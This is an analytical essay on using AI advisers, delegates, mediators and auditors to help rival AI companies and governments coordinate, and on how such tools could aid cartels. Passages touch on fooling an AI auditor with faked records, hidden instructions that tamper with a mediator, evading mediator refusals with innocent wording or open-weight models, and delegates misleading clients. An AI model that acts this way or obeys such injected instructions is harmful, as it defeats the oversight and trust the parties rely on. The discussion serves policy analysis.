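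In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard it would be to build such an AI. Today's companies can test their own models and have a fair idea of how strong their rivals' released ones are, so they are probably between the second and third situations. A mediator that told each company how strong the others were would move them toward the third. In the table, that lowers the risk in the first two rows and raises it in the last. If the two teams had an enmity of 1, sharing this information would never lower the risk.

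The model therefore gives a mediator reason to reveal no more than a deal requires, especially when the race is close. This can be difficult, because if the mediator proposes that one company pause for three months and the other for six, both can infer which one it thinks is ahead. Too much secrecy can also undermine the trust that an agreement needs, as Armstrong and colleagues note. The worst outcome would be for the companies to learn that they are nearly level and then fail to agree.

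### A mediator in locked hardware

People who worry about such a race have sketched a protocol that would let AI companies explore a joint slowdown without showing each other their positions. Nobody appears to have tried it. It has five steps:

1. The companies inspect and approve the mediator's code, including the instructions for its language model.
2. Each company encrypts a statement of what it would accept and sends it to the mediator.
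3. The language model looks for terms that would satisfy everyone. It runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that hides code and data even from the computer's owner. The hardware also provides attestation, a cryptographic proof that it is running the approved code.
4. The companies receive either a proposal or a message that no deal is possible.
5. If there is no deal, the system deletes everything they submitted.

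Cryptographic methods let several people compute a result without showing each other their inputs. For example, three colleagues could find out which of them earns the most without revealing their salaries. But these methods need a precisely defined calculation, and a company's conditions may not fit one. A company might agree to stop large training runs if its competitors did, but want an exception for safety research. A language model could identify that another company defines safety research more narrowly, and draft a definition that both could accept.

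The protocol is attractive mainly because it handles conditional offers. Suppose three companies would each pause if at least two others did, a fourth would pause only if everyone did, and a fifth would refuse. If no company wants to reveal its position first, all five carry on. The mediator could discover that the first three are willing to pause together.

Approving the code is hard because reading a language model's instructions reveals little about how it will weigh one company's demands against another's. The companies best able to supply a capable model are also the ones negotiating, so OpenAI, for example, might not trust a mediator that runs on Anthropic's Claude. The companies could use several models and require them to agree, but that would not remove a bias that all the models share.

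The locked hardware shifts the companies' trust to whoever designed and made the chip. Attestation shows which program is running but doesn't show that the chip has no flaws. The protocol should also use the newer US post-quantum encryption standards. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but these weaknesses do not affect the newer standards. With vulnerable encryption, someone could record the encrypted submissions and read them years after the mediator had deleted its own copies.

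The protocol does not ensure that the submissions are true. Suppose the leading company would give up 15% of its future profits in exchange for a joint slowdown, and its rival would accept 10%. If the rival claims to need 20%, the mediator will report that no deal is possible, even though one is. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that better rules would usually not prevent every such failure. A company's records also would not show how long a pause it would tolerate.

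The answers can also leak the secrets that the encryption protects. After a refusal at 20%, the rival could try again with 18%, then 16%, and so on. If the leader's limit is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the leader never changes its submission, seven well-chosen attempts are enough to find it. The protocol would therefore need to limit attempts, or bind companies to accept any proposal that meets their stated terms. When only two companies take part, each can also infer from "no deal" that the other's terms were incompatible with its own, whereas with three or more, a company couldn't be sure whose terms were incompatible.

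Even if all of this worked, the protocol would end with an agreement that somebody still had to keep.

### An AI auditor

Forethought's idea of confidential monitoring is a way to check compliance. If one company wants to prove something about its work to another without revealing its secrets, the two jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor searches the first company's data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports to both companies its conclusions, how satisfied it is with its access to the data, and whether anyone tried to mislead it. Afterward, the first company's data is deleted from the auditor's servers.

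An auditor that could see everything but reveal only whether a company had kept its promise could be more valuable than mediation for limiting a race. It would ease the conflict between monitoring and security that Coe and Vaynman described in arms control.

Forethought considers both secure high-stakes negotiation and an AI arbitrator whose fairness the parties can verify to be beyond present technology. It does not say the same of confidential monitoring, but it expects the most useful versions to need very high reliability. For now, it suggests laying the groundwork with legal, financial and supply-chain audits. More ambitious versions of monitoring would prove that the hardware was running the right program and could not secretly keep or send out data, and might eventually use robots to inspect offices and interview employees.

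The more audits an agreement requires, the more reliable the auditor needs to be. Suppose five companies agree to a pause and each is audited monthly. If the auditor wrongly reports a violation in 1% of audits, it will make a false accusation about once every 20 months. If companies really are violating the pause in 1% of audits and the auditor catches every violation, about half of its accusations will still be false. Each false accusation could end the agreement unless the companies have agreed on how to investigate accusations before acting on them.

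Faked or missing data can also fool an auditor. A company might hide a forbidden training run on computers it never mentions and show the auditor complete, consistent records for everything else. Forethought suggests building prototypes that try to detect whether the environment they are looking at is real or counterfeit. AI companies would be unusually hard to audit this way, because few organizations know more about how to mislead an AI system.

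Outside evidence such as chip purchases and electricity use would make this kind of deception harder. A second essay, Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, points out that only a handful of organizations could afford the largest training runs. Close human oversight is therefore feasible, with regular tests during training and outside supervisors working inside each company. The essay also acknowledges that someone might add dangerous abilities to a permitted model through further training, which could cost far less than the original run and be harder to spot.

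Monitoring can be useful even if it misses some violations. A company that cheats for a year before anyone notices might win the race, but if others catch it after a month, it gains only about a month. Detection helps only if the others can respond, by resuming their own work or imposing a penalty they agreed on in advance.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow it down. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts considered these steps important.

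The two governments' statements, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert.

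In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

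According to Bessent, Trump and Xi did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would be very hard to check, since a missile launch looks the same from abroad whether a person or a program approved it.

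Competition continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centers. Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

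There is no public sign that an AI mediator took part in any of these talks. Officials on either side may have used AI advisers to prepare, as Dmitriev said Russian negotiators could, but they would have had little reason to announce it.

Proposals for international control go much further than the two governments have. Forethought's essay on international AI projects discusses a joint project with a monopoly on the most dangerous kind of training. This covers very large runs intended to produce AI that can automate AI research or create catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could keep developing other kinds of advanced AI. The proposal would require far more trust and monitoring than the incident channel, which has no publicly announced procedures yet.

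### What the companies have done together

AI companies have cooperated on narrower problems. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated the safety of each other's models, but the International Center for Law & Economics notes that they tested only models that were already public. In August 2026, both joined an open letter urging faster work on cyber defense, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

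Anthropic and OpenAI's statement on cryptography went further because it included commitments. The companies said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods. Both also brought forward the date for moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, from several years away to the first half of 2027. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, called it a rare joint statement.

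This is a poor model for slowing the race because the incentives were very different. Each company benefits from securing its own systems even if the other does nothing, so neither has to worry much about the other cheating. They could also consult the US government about what to disclose and when. They did not announce a pause in research, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They mentioned no AI mediator, and it is hard to see what one would have added.

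A joint slowdown would be a much harder test. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company as saying it would expect to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The company made this conditional offer in public, without a secret protocol. Other companies may be keeping similar offers private, and a mediator could help find them. But the company's offer still depends on a way to verify what the others are doing.

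### Competition law

Even companies that trusted each other might hesitate to agree to slow down for safety, because such an agreement can look like a cartel. They would be holding back products that customers want, and a court would have to decide whether the danger justified it.

In the United States, the Sherman Antitrust Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare explains that courts treat price fixing and dividing markets as automatically illegal, but judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. Lawfare considers a coordinated pause a hard case. Under the rule of reason, the companies might also have trouble getting credit for preventing a disaster, because that is not obviously a benefit to competition.

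This uncertainty discourages even modest cooperation. According to Just Security, the law is too unclear for in-house lawyers to let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Small companies have even more trouble because legal review is harder for them to afford. Some of this caution may be excessive, and companies may use the law as an excuse not to cooperate, but researchers who need a lawyer's approval will be delayed either way.

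AI companies that agree with each other to slow development risk being sued. In September 2026, subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally made such an agreement and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) also reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government to regulate AI. The lawsuit is not evidence that the companies made an agreement.

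AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", which implies the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a pause that stopped smaller companies from catching up would profit the leaders even if it did nothing for safety.

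Narrower protection may have a better chance. When the US competition agencies requested comments, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market advocacy group, asked for guidance that would clearly permit cooperation on AI safety and cybersecurity. The US Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, concerns how antitrust law applies to companies that share information about the risks of advanced models. Judging by its stated purpose, the bill would make exchanging warnings easier but would not clearly protect a joint pause.

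Using an AI mediator would not exempt companies from competition law, because competitors can form an illegal agreement through a go-between as well as face to face. The secure-hardware protocol could add to the legal problem, because if companies sent secret messages to a shared system that then deleted them, a regulator would want to know what else they had discussed. The companies could invite the competition authority to inspect the code and keep a sealed record, but then the deletion would no longer be complete, and some companies might reveal less.

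A government could avoid this obstacle more simply by requiring all the leading companies to slow down, since they would then not need an agreement with each other. The companies might still use a mediator to work out a proposal for the government, though they would need legal advice on what they could tell each other.

### Which obstacle is in the way

The main obstacle differs from one possible agreement to another.

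| Possible agreement | Main obstacle in late 2026 | What an AI mediator could add |
|---|---|---|
| US–China slowdown | Lack of will, then verification | Little until both governments want one |
| Rules for the US–China alert channel | Unsettled terms | Draft definitions and procedures |
| Human control of military AI | Verification | Clearer wording, but no proof of compliance |
| Joint pause by AI companies | Verification and competition law | Conditional offers that nobody wants to make first |
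| Joint tests of unreleased models | Secrets and competition law | Rules on who sees which results |

The alert channel is the best fit for current technology. Both governments already want it, but they need to decide what counts as a serious incident, how soon to report it and who should answer. An AI mediator could compare their definitions in English and Chinese and point out cases that only one side would report. Experienced diplomats could do this too, so the benefit would mostly be speed.

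Some governments may look unwilling to slow AI development mainly because nobody has shown them a deal they would like. Trump has said he worries that new guardrails would make the United States lose its lead, which is an objection to particular terms. A limit that slowed the United States and China equally would preserve that lead. China might refuse because it would be agreeing to stay behind, but it might accept if it received something in return, such as access to chips or a share of the benefits. Finding such a deal is part of a mediator's job.

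Political will can also appear suddenly, for example after a serious accident. Governments might then have only weeks to agree on terms, and they would not trust a mediator they had never used. This is the best argument for building the tools now. Forethought's essay on international projects adds that a country can benefit when its rival also has the tools, since both sides must recognize that a treaty would help them before they can agree to it. It suggests that governments could pay for early development through grants, prizes or promises to buy a system that meets an agreed standard.

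The case against AI mediation is that the basic bargain is already clear, since one leading company has described it in a single sentence. The parties still lack a reliable way to check that the others have slowed down. If a mediator produced an attractive agreement without one, honest parties could slow down while a cheater caught up or pulled ahead. Even without an agreement, mediation could make a close race more dangerous by revealing how close it is.

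On present evidence, the objection is stronger for agreements to slow down, and spending on monitoring would probably do more to limit a race than spending on better mediators. Companies could try AI auditing without waiting for a pause. Two of them could ask an AI auditor to confirm that each had run the safety tests it promised before releasing a model, and have human auditors check the same records. A mistake would cause embarrassment but would not decide the race. The arrangement should also raise fewer problems under competition law, because neither company would be holding back a product.

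## Exploitation, collusion and safer designs

AI negotiation support can do harm in three ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. One party may out-bargain another because it has a better AI system. A mediator may leak a party's secrets or favor the other side. Or the parties may all gain from a deal that hurts people outside it, as when officers plot a coup or companies fix prices. An AI mediator that could help rival companies agree on a safety pause could also help them agree to raise prices.

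### When one of the parties loses out

How much a party loses to a better AI delegate depends largely on how easily that party can walk away. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the difference was only a couple of dollars per sale.

A biased mediator is more dangerous because the parties tell it things they wouldn't tell each other. If an investor in the laboratory owned the mediator, the mediator could use what the drug company told it to steer most of the joint gains to the laboratory. The company might still accept the deal because it couldn't tell that an honest mediator would have offered more. *Bilateral Bargaining with a Biased Intermediary* (Yamaguchi, 2025) models this kind of go-between, who shares one side's interests and earns a commission but cannot enforce anything.

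A mediator can be biased even if its owner has no stake in the dispute. In simulated diplomacy, some models treated languages and countries unequally. An outsider could also tamper with a mediator through hidden instructions, much as one entrant in the MIT competition did with rival agents.

Better technology should reduce most of these harms. Stronger security prevents leaks, better testing catches bias, and cheap access to good models narrows the gap between delegates. Better technology is less likely to reduce harm to outsiders, because both the parties and the tool's builders want it to work well for the parties.

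### How go-betweens have helped cartels

A cartel is a group of companies that agree not to compete, usually to keep prices high. Each member can gain by secretly undercutting the others, so cartels also have a commitment problem, which benefits their customers.

The Swiss consulting firm AC-Treuhand helped makers of heat stabilizers, a type of plastic additive, manage this problem. It hosted their meetings in Zurich, supplied them with sales data and monitored how they carried out their agreements, according to PYMNTS's *Brussels court of justice rules against cartel facilitators*. In 2015, the EU's highest court confirmed that AC-Treuhand was liable even though it was not in the stabilizer business. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2015) calls the judgment a landmark because the court had never ruled on this kind of help. The fine of €348,000, reported in Lexgo's *Court of Justice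 confirmed that cartel facilitators can be liable*, seems small for cartels that ran for up to 13 years.

Software can play a similar part. RealPage sells a program that collects rents and occupancy rates from competing landlords and recommends prices to them. The US Justice Department and eight states sued the company in 2024, alleging that it was helping landlords avoid competition. RealPage settled, accepting a three-year monitor and limits on its use of non-public data (Reuters, *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing*, 2025). It also may not help landlords discuss their pricing strategies (US Department of Justice), and it must stop training its models on data from active leases (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026).

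An intermediary can sometimes help a cartel more by withholding information than by sharing it. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study companies that sell the same product, so whichever charges least gets every customer. Only the intermediary knows how strong demand is, and it chooses what to tell them.

Take a simplified version with two companies and no production costs. At a price of *p*, customers buy 6 − *p* units when demand is weak and 10 − *p* when it is strong, and the two are equally likely. A company that undercuts its partner takes the partner's half of today's profit, but the cartel then collapses and it loses its own half of all future profits. Suppose each company values that future as much as 1.28 average periods. Neither will undercut as long as

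today's total profit ≤ 1.28 × average total profit

The most profitable prices are 3 when demand is weak and 5 when it is strong, with profits of 9 and 25. But 25 is more than 1.28 times the average profit of 17, so one company would undercut the other in strong periods. If both companies can see demand, their best option is to drop the price to 2 in strong periods, which lowers profit to 16, just enough to remove the temptation to undercut.

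If only the intermediary sees demand and it doesn't tell the companies what it sees, they can charge 4 in every period. They expect a profit of 16 each period, safely below the limit of about 20.5, and neither knows when undercutting would be most profitable. In the table, the customers' gain is the difference between what the product is worth to them and what they pay for it.

| | Both companies see demand | Only the intermediary sees it |
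|---|---|---|
| Price when demand is weak | 3 | 4 |
| Price when demand is strong | 2 | 4 |
| Companies' average total profit | 12.5 | 16 |
| Customers' average gain | 18.25 | 10 |

In the full model, the intermediary does even better by announcing demand when it is below a certain level and otherwise revealing only that it is above that level. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that a more accurate algorithm raises the cartel's profit. Greater accuracy also hurts customers whenever giving a monopolist better information would hurt them, which is often but not always the case. Sugaya and Wolitzky think the limited evidence on RealPage fits their model, but they add that RealPage may not have been trying to maximize landlords' joint profit.

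Secrecy has also helped a real cartel rig auctions. In *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner describe how the cartel hid the planned winner's bid from the members who were supposed to lose. A member who doesn't know the winning bid can't be sure of beating it, so cheating is less attractive.

### Why a better mediator makes collusion worse

Like honest groups, cartels need help finding acceptable terms, a safe way to share secrets, and some assurance that the others are keeping their word. An AI mediator that got better at providing these services to the laboratory and the drug company would also get better at providing them to a cartel. If it deleted everything afterward, it would also delete the evidence of collusion.

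Confidentiality matters even more to people plotting a coup. An officer who asks a colleague to join risks being reported. Something like the secure-hardware protocol could let each officer say in confidence that they would join if enough others did, and reveal nothing unless enough had agreed. This would remove most of the danger of speaking first, which now protects governments. AI companies would want the same feature for making conditional offers to pause.

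Developers can train a mediator to refuse requests that look illegal, which would stop careless users. More careful users could describe their plan in innocent terms or run an open-weight model, which anyone can modify to remove the refusals. It is also hard to tell from the text alone whether some agreements, such as a joint pause by AI companies, are legal.

Forethought worries that people may behave more selfishly once automated systems replace social ways of coordinating that reward good behavior. Its earlier essay, *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), warns about tools that let people commit to future actions. These tools could solve the commitment problem behind many failed agreements, but they would also make threats more believable and could start a race to extort others first.

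### Four roles compared

An AI monitor, such as Forethought's proposed auditor, checks whether parties are keeping a deal, while other AI roles help them reach one.

| Role | Who gains directly | How people could abuse it | What limits the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | The party that uses it | Finding the other side's weak points; collecting the user's secrets | The user still decides, and the other side can refuse |
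| AI delegate | The party it represents | Squeezing a weaker party; misleading its own client | Spending limits, and a client who can read the messages |
| AI mediator | All the parties, perhaps unequally | Leaks and favoritism; arranging collusion | The parties' consent; for outsiders, competition law and outside audits |
| AI monitor | Parties that keep their word | Spying during an audit; policing a cartel | Narrow questions and data deletion; for outsiders, oversight by a public authority |

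The roles of mediator and monitor have the most to offer the public, but they are also the most useful to a cartel, and AC-Treuhand performed both for cartels.

### Whom a mediator must be loyal to

Some legal scholars want companies that hold people's sensitive information to owe those people a legal duty of loyalty. Balkin (2015) calls such a company an information fiduciary. Doctors and lawyers must protect the secrets of the people they serve and may not use those secrets against them, and Balkin would place similar duties on companies like Facebook and Google. An AI mediator under such a duty could not sell the drug company's reservation point or secretly use it to help the laboratory.

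Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. What keeps people on Facebook for hours may be bad for them and good for profits, so directors who put users first would be failing shareholders. In *Symposium*, a short summary of the essay, Khan and Pozen trace the conflict to the business model, in which only advertisers pay. They also fear that the reassuring label "information fiduciary" would make stronger regulation less likely.

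Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, replies that this objection confuses the company with the people who run it. Balkin's duties would fall on the company, while the duty to serve shareholders falls on its directors, at least under the law of Delaware, where the relevant companies are incorporated. Tuch argues that corporate law would require directors to ensure the company met its obligations to users, even at some cost to shareholders. He also points out that strong self-interest is often the reason for imposing a fiduciary duty. Investment firms such as BlackRock owe duties to their clients and still make money for their owners. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* goes further and argues that Delaware law already contains a duty of this kind.

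Tuch seems to be right about the law, but the practical worry remains because a company may do only the minimum the law requires. Yang and Nyarko think the shareholder objection is weaker for an AI mediator that serves two people in one deal and makes no money from their information. Their experiment fits that description well, but a commercial mediator might depend on a large retailer that brings it thousands of disputes, while each supplier appears only once. The mediator would then have a reason to keep the retailer happy.

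A harder problem, which Tuch acknowledges, is that a fiduciary serving two clients with competing interests can face a real conflict of duties. Every mediator is in that position. The laboratory would prefer the deal that gives it 77.5 points and the company 52.5, while the company would prefer 70 each, and no mediator can be wholly loyal to both. The law could more realistically require a mediator to keep the parties' secrets, disclose who owns and pays it, and tell the parties beforehand how it will divide the gains.

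Even a perfect information fiduciary would not protect outsiders. A cartel's mediator could keep every member's secrets and treat all the members fairly while the cartel overcharged its customers.

### Which safeguards protect whom

Giving both sides the same model removes one source of unfairness, but they can still differ in their data, their instructions and how badly they need a deal. Both sides are also exposed to the same model's faults. A reader of *Defense favoured coordination design sketches*, the version of Forethought's essay on the LessWrong forum, pointed out that if Claude handled some type of conflict badly, every mediator built on it would tend to as well.

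Requiring both sides to accept a deal before it takes effect is stronger protection, especially after they have signed a first deal they can fall back on. It doesn't ensure a fair share of the gains, though, and it fails if a party misunderstands the terms.

The parties can also choose the mediator's operator together, which makes it harder for one side to install an operator that favors it. They would need to know who owns the operator, who else pays it and who could change the model during the talks. The operator would still have a lot of influence. One reader commented under Forethought's essay that power would gather with whoever controls the systems where people make agreements, as it does with whoever owns financial infrastructure.

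Human sign-off helps catch an AI delegate that has overspent or conceded something important. It works best if the person can read the messages between the delegates instead of relying on a delegate's summary. A manager who has to approve 500 small contracts in an afternoon will probably miss many of these problems.

None of these four safeguards protects outsiders. The members of a cartel could use the same model, choose an operator they all trust, accept its proposal unanimously and have a human executive sign it.

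An audit can protect outsiders only if the auditor answers to someone other than the parties, as RealPage's monitor does. Forethought describes another possibility for public institutions, in which an AI system searches confidential records inside a secure environment and passes only suspicious findings to human reviewers. A competition authority could search a mediator's sealed records in a similar way and let companies respond before it acted. This would probably deter companies that use mainstream services, but committed conspirators would look for a mediator that keeps no records. The authority would therefore also need the power to punish whoever ran one, as the EU punished AC-Treuhand.

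Audits are hardest to arrange when the parties are governments. Neither side in a territorial dispute would want the other's courts to inspect the records, and many governments would distrust an international body with that power. The most sensitive mediation may therefore have the least outside supervision.

### How good Forethought's replies are

Forethought takes these dangers seriously and still favors building some versions early. One of its replies is that the tools are useful enough for someone to build them anyway, probably with less thought about the risks. This is plausible for commercial tools, but it is a weaker argument for speeding them up than it looks. Suppose public support makes a tool arrive a few months sooner and changes nothing else. Then

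net effect = months gained × (monthly benefit − monthly harm)

If the tool was coming anyway, supporting it brings it forward by fewer months. This reduces the extra harm and the extra benefit by the same proportion, so a tool that does more harm than good is still not worth speeding up.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* gives a better reason to care about small gains in time. It accepts that support might bring some applications forward by only weeks or months, but argues that this could still matter if a protective tool arrived before the danger it was meant to address. For example, a working verification system would be much more useful before a crisis between AI powers than six months after it. This reasoning doesn't apply to delegates that negotiate routine purchases such as office supplies.

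According to Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), supporting negotiation tools would probably do little to speed up AI in general, because they are peripheral to core AI research. They might attract some investment to the field, but they might also draw talented people away from other AI work.

Forethought also replies that early work can shape which versions people build. This is a stronger argument than inevitability because such work could change the benefits and harms themselves. It is most convincing for things that outlast a particular model, such as tests for bias, rules about ownership and standards for sealed records, since a specific product could be obsolete within a year. A safe product also doesn't remove the unsafe ones, so a cartel can choose another mediator. Good standards will reach such users only if the law requires them.

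Forethought also hopes that better coordination will help the rest of society defend itself against abuse. Small groups with a clear common interest already find it fairly easy to organize, so making coordination easier might help large groups more. For example, ten thousand tenants have more to gain from a good facilitator than five landlords who can easily meet on their own. But Forethought expects wealthy users to adopt the more expensive tools first, so the landlords might have them years before the tenants do.

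Its last reply is that some versions carry little risk, and its main example is transparent facilitation. In one design, an AI system interviews up to 300 people, drafts a summary and revises it until most can support it. This looks fairly safe when everyone can see the process and the result. But it is an easier problem than negotiation, because people discussing a new park seldom have a reservation point to hide. The drug company would stop talking about patents if the laboratory could read every word.

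Transparency can be partial. A mediator's operator could publish the mediator's rules and the final agreement but keep the private interviews sealed. This would preserve most of the confidentiality that made the mediator useful to the parties. The approach would suit a city's contracts or a treaty that the legislature must approve anyway. But many companies would refuse to publish their prices, and a published deal can reveal something about each side's limits. Forethought describes a similar dilemma, which it has not solved, for AI systems that match people with possible partners. Making the data too open invites surveillance, but making it too private allows criminals to collude.

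### What the market will not pay for

Companies will pay for better delegates and advisers, and probably for mediators in ordinary commercial disputes, because they keep much of the benefit. Public money would add little, and the *Appendices* warn that it might replace private investment.

Forethought identifies two areas where commercial incentives are weaker. One is coordination by governments and very large groups, including diplomacy. The other is confidential monitoring, which may need large investments up front and benefits many people who won't pay for it. For example, two AI companies would not build a $50 million monitoring system, even together, if the agreement it made possible were worth $20 million to each of them and $1 billion to everyone else.

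The argument from neglect is good but incomplete, because a tool can also lack investors when nobody wants to use it. That may be true of neutral AI mediators for diplomacy. Funders could test this cheaply by asking several foreign ministries to agree on requirements before anyone builds a full system. If the ministries cannot agree on who would run it, more capable software will not help much.

The case for supporting monitoring is stronger, since the lack of verification is a known obstacle to agreements between AI developers. But monitoring can be dual use as well. Cartels fall apart when members cheat, and a cheap, confidential way to detect cheating would help them last longer. Funders could reduce this risk by paying for equipment and methods with a narrow purpose. A general-purpose auditor that can search any company's files would be very useful to landlords fixing rents, but a system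 that checks data centers for forbidden training runs would be of little use to them.
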